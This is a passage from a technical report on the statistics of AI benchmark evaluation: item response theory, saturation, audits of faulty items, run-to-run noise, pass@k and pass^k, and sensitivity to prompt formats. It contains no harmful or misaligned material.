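A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Discrimination (*a*) sets how steeply that chance rises with ability. A model one unit above the item's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time if *a* = 1 and 95% if *a* = 3.

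To find where an item is most informative, compare how much the success rate changes with ability to how noisy a single answer is. The slope of the curve is $aP(1-P)$, and the variance of one right-or-wrong answer is $P(1-P)$. Dividing the squared slope by the variance gives the Fisher information:

$$I(\theta) = \frac{[aP(1-P)]^2}{P(1-P)} = a^2P(1-P).$$

An item's information is largest at *P* = 0.5, so an item is most informative about a model whose ability matches the item's difficulty. At a 95% success rate the information is 19% of the peak, and at 99% it is 4%. Information from independent items adds up, and the standard error of the estimated ability is roughly one over the square root of the total. If a model passes each item 95% of the time, the test needs about five times as many items to be as precise as a test whose items the model passes half the time.

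Right-or-wrong scores are noisiest near 50%, but they also respond much more strongly to a change in ability there, which more than offsets the extra noise.

Real items need two more parameters. The curve in *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts at a floor *c*, the success rate from guessing, and levels off at a ceiling *d*, which may be below 100% if the question is flawed. Guessing reduces precision. A four-option item with a floor of 25% is most informative at a success rate of about 68%, and even there it gives only 62% as much information as an item of the same discrimination that nobody can guess.

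### From one item to a whole benchmark

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted the same kind of curve to entire benchmarks. If *C* is a model's capability and *D* a benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is

$$S = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(C - D)}}.$$

The slope parameter α is large when the benchmark's tasks are similar in difficulty and small when their difficulty varies widely. This statistical model underlies Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, which now combines 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models.

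The curve turns noise in a score into uncertainty about capability. Its slope at score *S* is $\alpha S(1-S)$, so if scores typically scatter by *s* around the curve, the uncertainty in capability is

$$\Delta C \approx \frac{s}{\alpha S(1-S)}.$$

An illustrative calculation with Epoch AI's public code converts scores on the private problems of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, into index values. A score of 50% implies an index value of 161.6, give or take 0.75, and a score of 95% implies 176, give or take 4. The uncertainty grows entirely because $S(1-S)$, where $S$ is the score, falls from 0.25 to 0.0475.

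The calculation assumes that *s* is the same at every score. Its creators warn that this is a poor assumption near the ends of the curve, where scores scatter less. If the scatter shrank as it does for an average of right-or-wrong answers, the uncertainty at 95% would be about 1.7 points instead of 4, still more than twice the uncertainty at 50%.

Sampling error causes only part of the scatter around the curve. Scores also deviate when a model is unusually good at one kind of work, which a single capability number can't represent. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on GeoBench, a benchmark that includes images.

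With a fixed number of items, a test can measure ability precisely over a narrow range or less precisely over a wide one. The table compares two tests of 1,000 items each, all with a discrimination of 1 and no guessing. The items in the narrow test all have the same difficulty, while those in the wide test have difficulties spread evenly over ten units.

| Model's ability above the centre of the test | Standard error of ability, narrow test | Standard error of ability, wide test |
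|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 | 0.101 |
| 2 | 0.098 | 0.103 |
| 4 | 0.238 | 0.117 |
| 6 | 0.637 | 0.193 |

The narrow test is better for models within about two units of its centre, but it quickly gets worse outside that range. It suits a buyer choosing among similar models today. Someone tracking progress over several years needs the wide test or a series of narrow tests linked on a common scale.

### Saturation

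*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its scores cannot reliably distinguish the top models and those models are close to the highest score that seems attainable. It calls a benchmark stagnated when the top models are indistinguishable but still far from that score, because a new kind of model may spread the scores out again. If the benchmark was valid, saturation may mean that models have mastered the task.

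Their saturation index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with its standard error:

$$\text{index} = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\mathrm{SE}}.$$

The saturation index is 1 when the five models are tied and approaches 0 as the gap grows. Of 60 widely used text benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the study classes as high or very high saturation. Saturation was only modestly less common among new benchmarks. Ulurmak and Kurban report that 42.9% of benchmarks under two years old were saturated, against 54.5% of those over five years old.

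The figure of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues compute the standard error. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they replace the number of items with its square root, so a benchmark of 10,000 items is treated as if it had 100. If its best model scores 92% and its fifth 90%, the index is 0.78, or high saturation. With all 10,000 items in the formula, the gap is almost five standard errors and the index is practically zero. When the researchers used the full number of items, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same category. The index is therefore a reasonable way to rank benchmarks by how tightly their top scores cluster, but it does not establish that nearly half of them can no longer separate the leading models.

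The study also found that keeping test data private did little to prevent saturation. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence.

Item-response models show the ceiling more directly. Zhou and colleagues fitted one to the answers of 12 AI models on 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. Item difficulties rarely exceeded 1.0 on their scale, while the best models, such as DeepSeek-V3, had abilities well above 3.0. When a model's ability is two units above an item's difficulty and the item's discrimination is 2, the model passes it 98% of the time, and the item gives about 7% of its peak information. Twelve right-or-wrong answers are too few to estimate four parameters reliably for any single item, so the individual values are rough. The overall pattern is more believable, and these benchmarks are even easier for current models, since those in the study date from around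 2024.

### Scoring benchmarks on discrimination

Several researchers have tried to reduce a benchmark's power to separate models to one number. Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, define a discriminability score as

$$\mathrm{DS} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of model scores}}{\text{mean model score}} \times \sqrt{\text{share of model pairs more than 2 points apart}}.$$

Across 11 models, the mathematics contest AIME 2024 received 0.74, MATH-500 received 0.16 and the science questions of ARC received 0.11. These numbers measure how far apart the models' scores lie, but resolution also depends on how precise those scores are, and the formula includes neither the standard error nor the number of items. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points and any difference between two models exceeds the two-point threshold, even though the standard error of a score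 near 50% is about 9 points. AIME 2024 may well separate a weak model from a strong one better than MATH-500 does, but its 0.74 is not evidence that it can separate two models of similar ability.

In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), most of them at the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), measure both signal and noise. They define signal as the largest difference between any two models' scores, divided by the mean score. Noise is the variation in a model's score between checkpoints, the copies saved at successive points in a training run. They measure it as the standard deviation over the last few checkpoints, also divided by the mean. On the harder part of ARC, the scores of one model with a billion parameters spanned 1.7 points across its final 30 checkpoints.

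Developers often train small models on several candidate datasets and pick the dataset that gives the best small model, hoping that the choice also holds for a large one. One experiment tested whether this works better on benchmarks with a higher ratio of signal to noise. It used 25 datasets, with models of 60 to 750 million parameters standing in for models of one billion. On benchmarks with a higher ratio, the small models predicted the order of the large ones more often (correlation 0.79). Neither signal nor noise alone was a good predictor.

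More items did not always help. In MMLU, the forerunner of MMLU-Pro, the 16 subjects with the highest ratios predicted the order of the large models 2.6 percentage points better than the full benchmark did. The researchers suggest that a low ratio may be a sign of poor questions, because ten of the 20 subjects with the most labelling errors were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. That is only a little more than the seven or so expected by chance, since MMLU has 57 subjects. The ratio is a good guide for people who train models, but a reader comparing two finished models has to worry about sampling noise, which can be low even when checkpoint noise is high.

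### Why faulty items matter most near the top

An item is faulty if its answer key is wrong, its question is ambiguous, or its tests reject correct work or accept incomplete work. In a hypothetical coding benchmark of 500 tasks, one model passes 98% of sound tasks, another passes 95%, and their failures are unrelated. The table shows what happens if 50 of the tasks are faulty.

| Broken tasks | Expected lead (tasks) | Standard error of the lead (tasks) | Power at the 5% level |
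|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 5.8 | 74% |
| 50 that both models always fail | 13.5 | 5.5 | 69% |
| 50 that each model passes half the time, by luck | 13.5 | 7.4 | 44% |

Tasks that nobody can pass reduce resolution only slightly, but they hide saturation. The two models would score 88.2% and 85.5%, and the benchmark would appear to have twelve points of headroom, most of it unreachable. Broken tasks that models pass or fail by luck reduce resolution more. They raise the standard error by 35%, because strong models disagree so rarely on sound tasks that the broken ones account for almost half of the noise. For two models that pass 60% and 57% of sound tasks, the same 50 broken tasks would raise the standard error by only about 6%.

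Faulty items can also reverse the ranking of two models. If the weaker model had memorised the flawed answers to 14 of the 50 tasks and the stronger model had memorised none, the weaker model would score slightly higher.

As models improve, faulty items account for a growing share of their failures. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's items are faulty and impossible to pass. They make up about a tenth of the failures of a model that passes half of the sound items, and about half of the failures of one that passes 95%. An auditor who examines only a strong model's failures will therefore find a much higher proportion of faulty items than the benchmark as a whole contains.

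### What audits have found

The first large audit of 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, had engineers review 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. The engineers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%), or about 16% of the full benchmark. A model that passed every task except these 82 would score about 84%. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the preceding six months.

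The most common fault was tests that required details missing from the task description. In one case the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution fails unless it happens to use that name. GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, the model recalled the release notes that introduced the parameter the tests required. Faults of this kind give an advantage to models that have memorised the missing details.

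OpenAI told developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. A review by AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate review by software engineers put the number at 249 (34.1%). If the broken tasks were all impossible, no model could score much above 70%, so models must be passing many of them. Some have such thin tests that an incomplete fix passes, so the score includes undeserved successes as well as undeserved failures.

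Experts carefully wrote the problems in the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, but many were still faulty. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that a revision in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12. A month earlier, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* had reported that an AI-assisted review found fatal errors in about a third, so the full human review raised the count. Scores rose after the revision and the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a repost of Epoch AI's announcements.

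Epoch AI's index adjusts scores on the old version by dividing them by the share of problems that are sound. With 43% of problems faulty, a raw score of 40% becomes about 70%. The correction is sensible if models always fail faulty problems, but it gives too high a value if they sometimes match a wrong answer key.

For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), faculty and graduate researchers audited six physics benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy over four attempts on three of these benchmarks, before and after correction.

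| Benchmark | Questions before and after | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6-Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMT-Benchmark | 50, 49 | 53.5% → 85.2% | 61.0% → 87.2% | 50.5% → 78.1% |
| HLE-Physics | 202, 116 | 47.0% → 75.7% | 47.3% → 78.7% | 41.0% → 64.9% |
| PHYBench | 100, 87 | 39.5% → 87.6% | 26.5% → 90.2% | 46.5% → 89.9% |

CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, gives the cleanest evidence of how faulty items affect scores. The researchers dropped one of the 50 questions, repaired 29 of the others, and used the same evaluator before and after. The models stayed in the same order, but GPT-5.6-Sol's lead over Fable 5 shrank from 7.5 points to 2.0, while Fable 5's lead over Gemini grew from 3.0 to 7.1. With only 49 questions, none of these gaps is precise.

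On PHYBench, the corrections moved GPT-5.6-Sol from last place to first, mostly because the grader had rejected correct answers written in an equivalent form. Its final lead of 0.3 points over Gemini is too small to settle the order. The audit also favours GPT-5.6-Sol. On PHYBench, HLE-Physics and two other benchmarks, the experts reviewed only questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong, and then removed the flawed ones. Flawed questions that hurt only the other two models therefore stayed in. The audit gives convincing evidence of a large rise in all three models' scores, but it does not establish the corrected rankings on these four benchmarks.

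Expert audits are slow, but patterns in models' answers can help auditors choose which items to check. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) fitted item-response curves to the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks. For each item, they compared a curve on which very strong models always match the answer key with one on which such models never do. If the second fits better, the key is suspect. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% were mislabelled. A much simpler method, counting how many of the ten best models disagree with the key, reached 91.5%.

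GPT-5.4 judged which items were mislabelled by weighing the opinions of several strong models, so an error that strong models share could be mistaken for an error in the key. This is most likely on questions at the limit of current ability. For this reason, Land and Bikel did not adjudicate the expert-written questions of GPQA Diamond and counted their keys as correct. They also found that one model agreed with the suspected wrong keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models, which suggests that it was trained on the flawed labels or tuned to the benchmark.

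### Restoring resolution

Harder items counter saturation because, as the item-response curve shows, they move the peak of the information towards the strongest models. They don't stay useful for long, though, and SWE-Bench Pro lasted only eight months. Difficult items are also harder to check, and designers who keep whatever current models fail collect faulty items along with difficult ones. Dropping items that every model passes, as Terminal-Bench 4.0 did, saves money without changing the order of the models, but it lowers all the scores. This matters if a fixed threshold applies, as it may for tests of dangerous capabilities.

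When small models fail nearly every item, a finer scoring rule can help more than new items. Heineman and colleagues replaced right-or-wrong scores with the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. The signal-to-noise ratio rose from 1.2 to 7.0 on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K and from 2.0 to 41.8 on the programming problems of MBPP. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, and it measures something slightly different from whether the model can produce the answer.

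How well an item separates strong models depends on its difficulty as well as its discrimination. When Zhou and colleagues selected the 1,000 items with the highest discrimination, their strong models all scored the same, because the steep part of the items' curves lay between the weak models and the strong ones. Selecting by Fisher information, which also accounts for difficulty, gave a ranking of the strong models that agreed much better with human preferences. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, rose from 0.24 with all items to 0.90. With seven models, this means that 20 of the 21 pairs matched the human order, up from 13. The researchers chose the items using the same models that they then ranked, so the improvement may be smaller for new models.

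A screened subset of items can estimate a benchmark's full score well, with less compute. In *MetaEval*, Wang, Wu and colleagues measured item discrimination on 213 models and estimated MMLU-Pro scores from 2.5% of the items, with an average error of 1.2 points. That is accurate enough to place a model roughly on the leaderboard, but not to order neighbouring models, some of which are less than a point apart.

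Reweighting keeps every item but counts some more than others. If the two-parameter curve is right, the best weight for an item is its discrimination, and the weighted total keeps all the information about ability that the answers contain. But these weights change what the test measures. A topic on which all current models do equally well would count for very little, however important it is to users.

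Adaptive testing chooses items separately for each model instead of using one subset for all of them. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) found that the most informative items in HellaSwag change drastically as a model improves during training. In the procedure that *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes, the evaluator starts with an estimate of the model's ability, gives the model the item with the most Fisher information at that estimate, updates the estimate from the answer, and repeats. But two models tested this way may answer mostly different items, which loses the gain from pairing, and the comparison depends on item parameters estimated from earlier models.

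All of these methods can overfit to the models at hand. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of computer-use agents, tested selection methods on OSWorld. It chose 32 tasks with one of nine agents left out, then used them to predict that agent's full score. A method inspired by item response theory was off by 8.1 points on average, compared with 5.9 for random choice and 5.1 for random choice within bands of difficulty. Eight agents were evidently too few to learn which tasks are informative.

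Selection can also be unfair to a particular model. Suppose models A and B each pass 80% of a large pool of items, with a correlation of 0.5 between their results, and a designer keeps only the items that A failed. If both models repeat their earlier answers, A scores 0% and B scores 40%, although they are equally able. In practice, A's score would recover a little on a second run because some of its failures were bad luck, but the comparison would still favor B. It is also unknown how quickly a selection goes out of date. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026), which studies the related problem of choosing a few benchmarks to represent many, leaves that question open and warns that developers could overfit to the narrow set that remains.

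## Variation between repeated runs

A model can fail an item on one run and pass it on the next, so its score usually changes between runs even when the items, prompt and settings stay the same. This happens because language models choose their words partly at random, and because the computers that run them don't always do the arithmetic in the same order.

### Why identical runs differ

Above temperature zero, sampling is random by design, so the same prompt can produce different text on each run. The text often varies at temperature zero too, even though the software always takes the most probable token and should therefore produce the same text every time.

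The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the problem to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the order in which it adds numbers depends on how many requests are in the batch, which varies with the server's load. The evaluator cannot see that load. When two tokens are almost equally probable, the tiny rounding differences can change which one ranks higher, and the model then continues from a different token.

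The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the order in which it added numbers, all 1,000 responses were identical, but a test workload that had taken 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown of about 34%. Turning batching off also prevents the variation, but Gond, Kamath and colleagues warn in *LLM-42* that it severely reduces the number of requests a server can handle.

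Long chains of reasoning give rounding more chances to change an answer. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at temperature zero on twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the combinations with BF16, a common 16-bit number format. That is about as large as 30 independent answers can produce. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviation was zero. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, it was 1.04 points with BF16 and 0.12 with 32-bit numbers. The twelve set-ups are not exact repeats, but batch size also varies on an ordinary server.

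Rounding can also change the text when the temperature is above zero, even with a fixed random seed, but it probably adds little to the noise of an evaluation that already samples its answers. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that rounding mainly affects tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8. Yuan and colleagues argue that it adds to the noise of sampling. When they averaged 16 sampled answers per AIME problem, the BF16 scores of the same DeepSeek model still had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across set-ups. But sampling alone would produce about that much. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured a standard deviation of 6.3 points between single runs of this model, which averaging 16 runs would reduce to 1.6.

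### Variance within items and between items

The variance of item scores comes partly from differences in difficulty between items and partly from chance in each attempt. If a model passes an item with probability *x*, the variance between attempts at that item is *x*(1 − *x*). This is 0.25 for an item the model passes half the time, 0.09 for one it passes 90% of the time, and zero for one it always passes or always fails.

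Suppose two models both average 50% on 100 items. One always passes the same 50 items and fails the rest, so it scores 50% on every run. The other has an even chance of passing each item, so its score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points. The usual standard error from a single run is 5 points for both models, because it covers both the variance from sampling items and the variance between runs. Adding the variance between runs to this standard error would count it twice.

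Reporting only the variation between runs leaves out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of items. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images, reports standard deviations below 0.5 points across three runs at temperature zero and warns readers not to treat them as confidence intervals.

The variation between repeated runs on the same items often comes from a minority of those items. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times on 32 test cases. The agent passed 15 cases every time and failed one every time, so all the variation in passes and failures came from the other 16. The overall quality index varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a scale of 100.

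### How much repeated answers help

Miller works through an example in which the success rates of the items range evenly from 0 to 1. The variance of these rates is 1/12. The average of *x*(1 − *x*) is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, so the total variance of one answer is 1/4. If the model answers each item *K* times and the evaluator averages the results, only the second part shrinks:

$$\frac{1}{12} + \frac{1}{6K} = \frac{1}{4}\times\frac{1 + 2/K}{3}.$$

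| Answers per item (*K*) | Variance, relative to one answer | Standard error, relative to one answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 67% | 82% |
| 4 | 50% | 71% |
| 10 | 40% | 63% |
| 100 | 34% | 58% |
| Unlimited | 33% | 58% |

The second answer to each item removes a third of the variance, and the next 98 together remove about another third. The remaining third comes from the choice of items, so repetition can't reduce it. Using ten times as many items, with one answer each, would cut the variance to 10% of its original value, while collecting ten answers to each of the old items would cut it only to 40%. Repeated answers are therefore most useful when the evaluator has no more items.

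Repeated answers help more when two models are compared on the same items, because pairing has already removed much of the variance between items. In Miller's example, if the two models' success rates have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference is 1/12 + 1/(3*K*), where *K* is the number of answers per item. Unlimited answers would cut this variance to a fifth of its value with one answer per item, compared with a third for a single model's score.

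Wang found that averaging several answers per question often helps real comparisons even more. For pairs of finished models on MATH-500, the choice of items typically contributed less than half as much standard error as the randomness of the answers. For two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, it contributed about a sixth as much on SWE-bench Verified. In that case, averaging 36 answers per task would reduce the standard error of the difference to about a quarter of its value with one answer per task.

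Evaluators often estimate the noise between runs by running a benchmark a few times and taking the standard deviation of the total scores, but this estimate is poor. Wang simulated a model answering 100 items five times each, with a 50% chance of being correct each time. Estimating the variance from the five totals gives a typical error of about 70%. Calculating the variance within each item and then averaging over the items gives an error of about 3% from the same data.

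### Lowering the temperature

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the variance within items, and illustrates why with true-or-false questions that the model answers with a single token. Suppose its success rates again range evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature zero the model always gives its most probable answer, so it passes every item whose success rate was above one half and fails every item below. This eliminates the variance within items but raises the variance between items from 1/12 to 1/4. A single run is as noisy as before, and repeating it no longer reduces the noise.

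The lower temperature can also bias the score. If the items' success rates are spread evenly between one third and 1, the model averages 67% at the original temperature. At temperature zero it passes the three quarters of items with rates above one half, so its score rises to 75%. The variance between items grows about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16.

Wang found the same shift between sources of noise on CRUXEval, a benchmark of reasoning about code. The total noise was similar at temperatures of 0.8 and 0.2, but most of it came from the randomness of the answers at 0.8 and from the choice of items at 0.2.

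For multiple-choice questions that need no written reasoning, Miller recommends scoring each question by the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. This removes the variance between repeated answers to the same question without changing the model's behaviour. Models that reason before they answer need repeated sampling instead.

### Random seeds on small mathematics benchmarks

A random seed is the number that starts the computer's sequence of random draws, and evaluators change it to get a fresh set of answers. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested small reasoning models with ten seeds on AIME 2024. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill averaged 28.7% with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. On MATH-500, with only three seeds, it averaged 84.9% with a standard deviation of 0.3. Similar models on MATH-500 had standard deviations from 0.1 to 1.9 points, a range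 that probably reflects the small number of runs more than differences between the models. The paper's text also gives the standard deviation across seeds as 5 to 15 points. The upper figure can't be right for AIME, because a score based on 30 independent answers has a standard deviation of at most about 9 points.

Several papers had reported large gains from further training of this model. Open-RS2, one of the resulting models, averaged 31.3% in the new tests, 2.6 points above the original model, but the standard error of that difference was about 2.9 even after ten runs of each model. DeepScaleR scored 8.3 points above the original, with a standard error of about 2.6, and 8.0 points above it on the next year's problems, so its improvement looks real. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on benchmarks this small.

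More answers per problem reduce the noise about as much as theory predicts. A single-run standard deviation of 5 points should fall to about 0.9 with 32 answers per problem. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) used that many on AIME 2024 and measured 0.7 to 1.2 points across three seeds.

Training also uses random seeds, and changing the seed can affect scores far more than sampling new answers from the same model. In *Projected Distillation* (2026), three models trained by the same method with different seeds scored 74.9%, 31.1% and 68.8% on MATH-500. Sampling new answers from one model typically changed its scores on large benchmarks by only 0.6 points. Someone choosing between finished models can ignore training seeds, but showing that one training method is better than another requires several models trained with different seeds.

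### Coding agents

An agent takes many steps, and each depends on the results of earlier ones, so repeated runs can diverge. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much results vary between runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They tested Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (Qwen3-32B with further training for coding) and the larger Devstral-2. Each model ran in two scaffolds, nano-agent and R2E-Gym, and at two temperatures, zero and the one its developers recommend. Ten runs of each of the twelve configurations produced 60,000 recorded task attempts.

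The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. Standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points. These figures agree, since the range of ten random draws averages about three standard deviations. A developer who published the best of ten runs would gain about 2.3 points at the median standard deviation of 1.5, without any change to the agent.

DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved an average of 34.4% of tasks across repeated runs, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The usual standard error for one run at that score is 2.1 points. Random variation between attempts at the same task therefore accounts for roughly half of the total variance, and differences between tasks account for the rest.

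At temperature zero, the standard deviation of scores across runs stayed the same or rose for every pairing of model and scaffold, though ten runs are too few to establish a small increase. The change in temperature also affected how well some agents performed. In nano-agent, DeepSWE-preview fell from 31.4% at its recommended temperature to 20.4% at zero, while Devstral-2 scored almost the same at both settings (63.5% and 63.8%).

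The runs separated early. Two runs of DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent first differed at a median of token 5 at the recommended temperature and token 56 at temperature zero. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B had to change how the web framework Django splits lists into pages. Its reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, until one run continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed, while the second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and succeeded.

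For two agents with a standard deviation of σ between runs, the number of runs each needs to reveal a true gap of Δ with 80% power is

$$n = 2\left(\frac{2.80\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

At σ = 1.5 points, detecting a two-point gap between two agents takes 9 runs of each, and detecting a one-point gap takes 36. These run counts account only for noise between runs, so they apply to benchmark accuracy, not generalized accuracy.

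Some agents vary much more between runs. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) repeated runs of many agent configurations on four tasks and found that 42% of configuration-task pairs finished in some runs but not in others. When failed runs were included, differences between configurations explained only 39.4% of the variance in scores. This share is the reliability of a single run, and averaging five independent runs would raise reliability to about 76%.

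A ranking can stay mostly the same when scores vary between runs, if the agents' scores are far enough apart. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on making programs faster, ran eight agents three times. The leader scored 34.6%, 32.7% and 40.2%, but came first each time. Between any two runs, only two or three of the 28 pairs of agents changed order, and these changes were all between third and fourth place or among fifth to seventh.

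### Average success, pass@k and pass^k

Two agents with the same average can differ greatly in how consistently they succeed. If an agent solves task *i* with probability $x_i$, three common measures over *n* tasks are

$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i, \qquad \text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[1-(1-x_i)^k\right], \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i^k.$$

Average success, also called pass@1, is the chance that one attempt succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. Which of two models ranks higher can depend on the measure, as in this example with 100 tasks.

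| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks it always solves | 60 | 30 |
| Tasks it solves half the time | 10 | 60 |
| Tasks it never solves | 30 | 10 |
| Average success | 65.0% | 60.0% |
| pass@3 | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| pass^3 | 61.3% | 37.5% |

On a task that a model solves half the time, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%, and the chance that all three succeed is 12.5%. Model B's pass@3 is therefore 30% + 60% × 0.875 = 82.5%. Model A is better on average and more consistent, but B is more likely to find a solution if someone can check its attempts. With more attempts, pass@k approaches the share of tasks a model can ever solve (70% for A and 90% for B), and pass^k approaches the share it always solves.

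In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave each model 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. GPT-5.6-sol averaged 61.9% and GPT-6 Astra 58.3%, a gap that may be due to the choice of tasks. But Astra solved 46.9% of tasks in all 20 attempts, compared with 22.0% for GPT-5.6-sol. The published standard errors imply that chance differences between attempts at the same task made up about 43% of the variance in single-attempt results for GPT-5.6-sol, and only about 15% for Astra.

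Pass@k is useful when a test suite, proof checker or similar tool can identify the successful attempt. For an agent that repeats a customer's task without supervision, pass^k is more informative. Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of the business tasks at least once in 20 attempts but only 17.6% in all 20, so a customer who saw only its pass@20 would badly overestimate its reliability.

The average success rate does not determine pass@5 or pass^5. If DeepSWE-preview had the same 34.4% chance on every task in R2E-Gym, its pass@5 would be 88% and its pass^5 about 0.5%. Bjarnason and colleagues measured 52.9% and 15.5%, because the agent solves some tasks nearly always and others almost never.

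Estimating these measures takes some care. Suppose an agent succeeds in four of five attempts at a task. Its observed success rate is 0.8, and cubing it gives a pass^3 of 51%. This method is too high on average. The unbiased estimate considers every way to choose three of the five attempts. Four of these ten sets contain only successes, so the estimate is 40%. For *C* successes in *N* attempts, the general formulas are

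$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{N-C}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}, \qquad \widehat{\text{pass\textasciicircum}k} = \frac{\binom{C}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}},$$

averaged over the tasks. The formulas work with *N* equal to *k*, but *Projected Distillation* notes that the pass@k estimate is then noisier than one from more attempts.

Training can raise average success without much change in pass@k. In the tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues, DeepScaleR beat the model it was trained from by 9.0 points on average success on AIME 2024, but by only 0.6 points on pass@5. On AMC 2023, a set of 40 easier competition problems, it led by 6.1 points on average success but trailed by 1.8 on pass@5. With so few problems, the deficit could be noise, but the pattern suggests that training mostly made the model more consistent on problems it could already solve sometimes.

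## Prompt templates and instructions

Averaging many runs with one template reduces sampling noise but doesn't show whether another template would give a different score. Researchers have debated since 2023 how much templates affect scores. Early studies found very large effects on small models, but a later one attributed most of them to crude scoring. Newer models seem less sensitive to the template on ordinary question sets, with some important exceptions.

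### Equivalent formats

Papers on language models used to say little about prompt formatting because researchers assumed that it hardly mattered. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, tested this assumption with a tool called FormatSpread. It describes a format as a series of fields, each with a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. The tool keeps the descriptors and their order but varies the separators, spacing, capitalization and answer option labels. For example, it might change "Passage: … || Answer: …" to "PASSAGE - …, ANSWER - …", which means the same to a human reader.

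Testing every format on every question would take too much compute, so FormatSpread uses Thompson sampling to concentrate on the formats most likely to have the highest or lowest accuracy. It describes each format's plausible accuracies with a Beta distribution, as in the Bayesian intervals for small benchmarks. In each round, it draws one accuracy at random from every format's distribution and tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions. Poor formats soon stop being selected. Halfway through its budget, the tool switches to searching for the worst format in the same way. The spread is the accuracy of the best format minus that of the worst.

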